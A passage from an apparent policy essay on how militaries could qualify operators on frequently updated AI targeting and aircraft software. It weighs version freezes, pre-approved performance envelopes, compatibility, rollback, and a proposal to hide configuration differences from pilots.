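| Use the new version after training | 60 | 30 |

If operators accept everything, holding back the new version only does harm. If they know the old version well, releasing the new one at once makes their results slightly worse until they have trained on it. A commander could therefore reasonably send an urgent update straight to units with little experience and briefly hold it back from the most experienced ones. The table counts all errors equally, though, and an update that stops a new enemy missile may be worth many extra false marks elsewhere.

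### Alternatives to qualifying on every version

The simplest alternative is to freeze one version throughout a deployment. With two six-month deployments a year, operators would train on at most two versions, which would take 2 to 16 hours at the earlier rates. They would have months to learn accurately how each version behaves, and instructors, simulators and units would all use the same software.

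The drawback of freezing a version is that the model becomes outdated. Novak writes that a learned system gets worse when conditions drift away from its training data, so developers will have to retrain fielded systems regularly. In a war, the enemy would deliberately speed up this drift. A freeze also needs an exception for dangerous faults, because a rule against updates during a deployment would have kept the corrected Patriot software out of Dhahran for even longer.

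Another option is to approve a performance envelope in advance. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration does something similar for some medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new application for each one.

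For a weapon, the board might allow any version that recognizes the same types of vehicle in the same terrain, is at least as accurate as the baseline, and introduces new errors on no more than 2 percent of test images. The version in the earlier example would fall outside these limits because it has new errors on 5 percent. The board could also set stricter limits for particular objects. To be 95 percent confident that a model marks fewer than 1 percent of coaches as armor, the board would need to test it on 299 images of different coaches and find none marked as armor. This takes much less work than testing 299 operators, but it covers only the objects that the board thought of.

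Operators would then qualify on the envelope rather than on a version. The main difficulty is that they would have to be ready for any mistake the envelope permits. If the envelope is wide, an operator has to check so many marks that the system saves her little work, and if it is narrow, most retrained versions fall outside it and need separate training. An envelope probably works best for routine retraining on similar data, where the versions differ little.

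A military could also require developers to make updates compatible, though this would reduce accuracy somewhat. Developers could train for compatibility directly, or they could train many models and select the one that does best in stress tests, an idea Novak mentions for a different purpose. For example, a developer could produce ten candidates for version 5, and the board could choose the one with the fewest new errors among those that are accurate enough.

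Compatibility reduces the training burden but does not remove it, because even the better methods described earlier left many new errors. If units use several versions, developers must also choose which ones the new version should be compatible with.

Rolling back to an earlier version is the fastest response to a bad update, since testers and operators already know that version. It is useful in an emergency but a weak substitute for qualification, because it brings back the faults that the update had corrected, and an enemy may have learned to exploit them. Operators also lose the habits they formed on the earlier version, so the board would have to decide how long a qualification lasts after an operator stops using that version, much as the FAA limits how long pilots can go without recent practice.

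These options work better together. A military could freeze a version for each deployment, allow urgent updates inside an approved envelope, and keep the previous version installed for emergencies. It could then run operator trials only on the new version that starts each deployment. That would mean two large trials a year instead of twelve. Each would need 59 operators, which is demanding but feasible for a widely used weapon.

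### Heinitz's case for telling pilots less

Heinitz would avoid most of this work by making updates matter less to aircrew. He argues that in a squadron of 18 to 24 fighters, an engine manufacturer that continuously releases small improvements will finish the second before mechanics have fitted the first to every jet, so the squadron could have three kinds of engine at once. If suppliers of sensors, computers, radios, electronic warfare equipment, weapon mounts and cockpit instruments do the same, every jet could differ from the others indefinitely.

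His point counts against qualifying people on complete configurations. He names six systems besides the engine, and if each came in just two versions, there would be 64 combinations, more than the squadron has jets. No pilot could train on all of them. Pilots also often switch jets at short notice because of a fault, so they couldn't prepare for just one combination either.

The software he proposes would calculate each jet's takeoff performance, plan fuel for the whole formation, and offer tactical options. In one of his examples, one jet carries a new long-range missile and another has an engine that lets it fly higher. The second jet may be able to shoot farther with its older missile, because missiles travel farther when launched from higher up. Few pilots could work this out in combat, but developers could train an algorithm on many simulated fights, and the pilot would pick from the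 options it produced.

Heinitz presents this as another step in a long development. Gunpowder removed the need for a strong arm, and guided missiles removed the need to aim. Software would now take over much of the choice of target and timing, and the commander would supply the intent. But an archer who switched to a gun could still see his target, while a pilot who approves a target chosen by software may have no independent way to tell whether it is the right one.

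Some evidence suggests that fleets are becoming more mixed. Heinitz cites a 2023 GAO report that counted at least 14 versions of the F-35, which nominally has three. GAO linked this to maintenance problems. Heinitz acknowledges that no reports describe tactical problems for pilots, so the difficulty he wants to solve is still mostly a prediction. He suggests that delays to the F-35's combat upgrades may explain the lack of reports.

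In the story that opens his article, the pilot's uncrewed aircraft are of five types, but all of them run the same version of the autonomy software. This helps her because she has one piece of software to understand instead of many combinations of equipment. But it also means she depends heavily on that software, which developers updated two days earlier. If the update contained a new error, every aircraft in her formation would make it.

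The pilot also remembers little about the new missile except its name. She can accept or refuse the software's launch options but has little basis for refusing one. Hawley concluded from the Patriot shootings that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, and the same could be true of a well-trained pilot who lacks the relevant knowledge. Contrary to Heinitz, the FAA states that experience with complex automation has shown that it is important for pilots to understand well how the automation works and how it can malfunction.

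MCAS is an awkward precedent for his proposal, because it also hid a difference in handling until a sensor failed. Software that hides differences between 24 jets could save pilots a lot of training, but when it failed, they would be flying a jet whose real characteristics they had never learned.

His idea is still compatible with version-specific qualification. Pilots could skip most training on individual engines, radios and missiles if they qualified carefully on the software that turns those differences into options. The air force would have to keep that software stable for months at a time and test how pilots handle cases where its options are bad. It would also have to retest the software whenever a new engine or missile changed those options, even if nobody had retrained the software.
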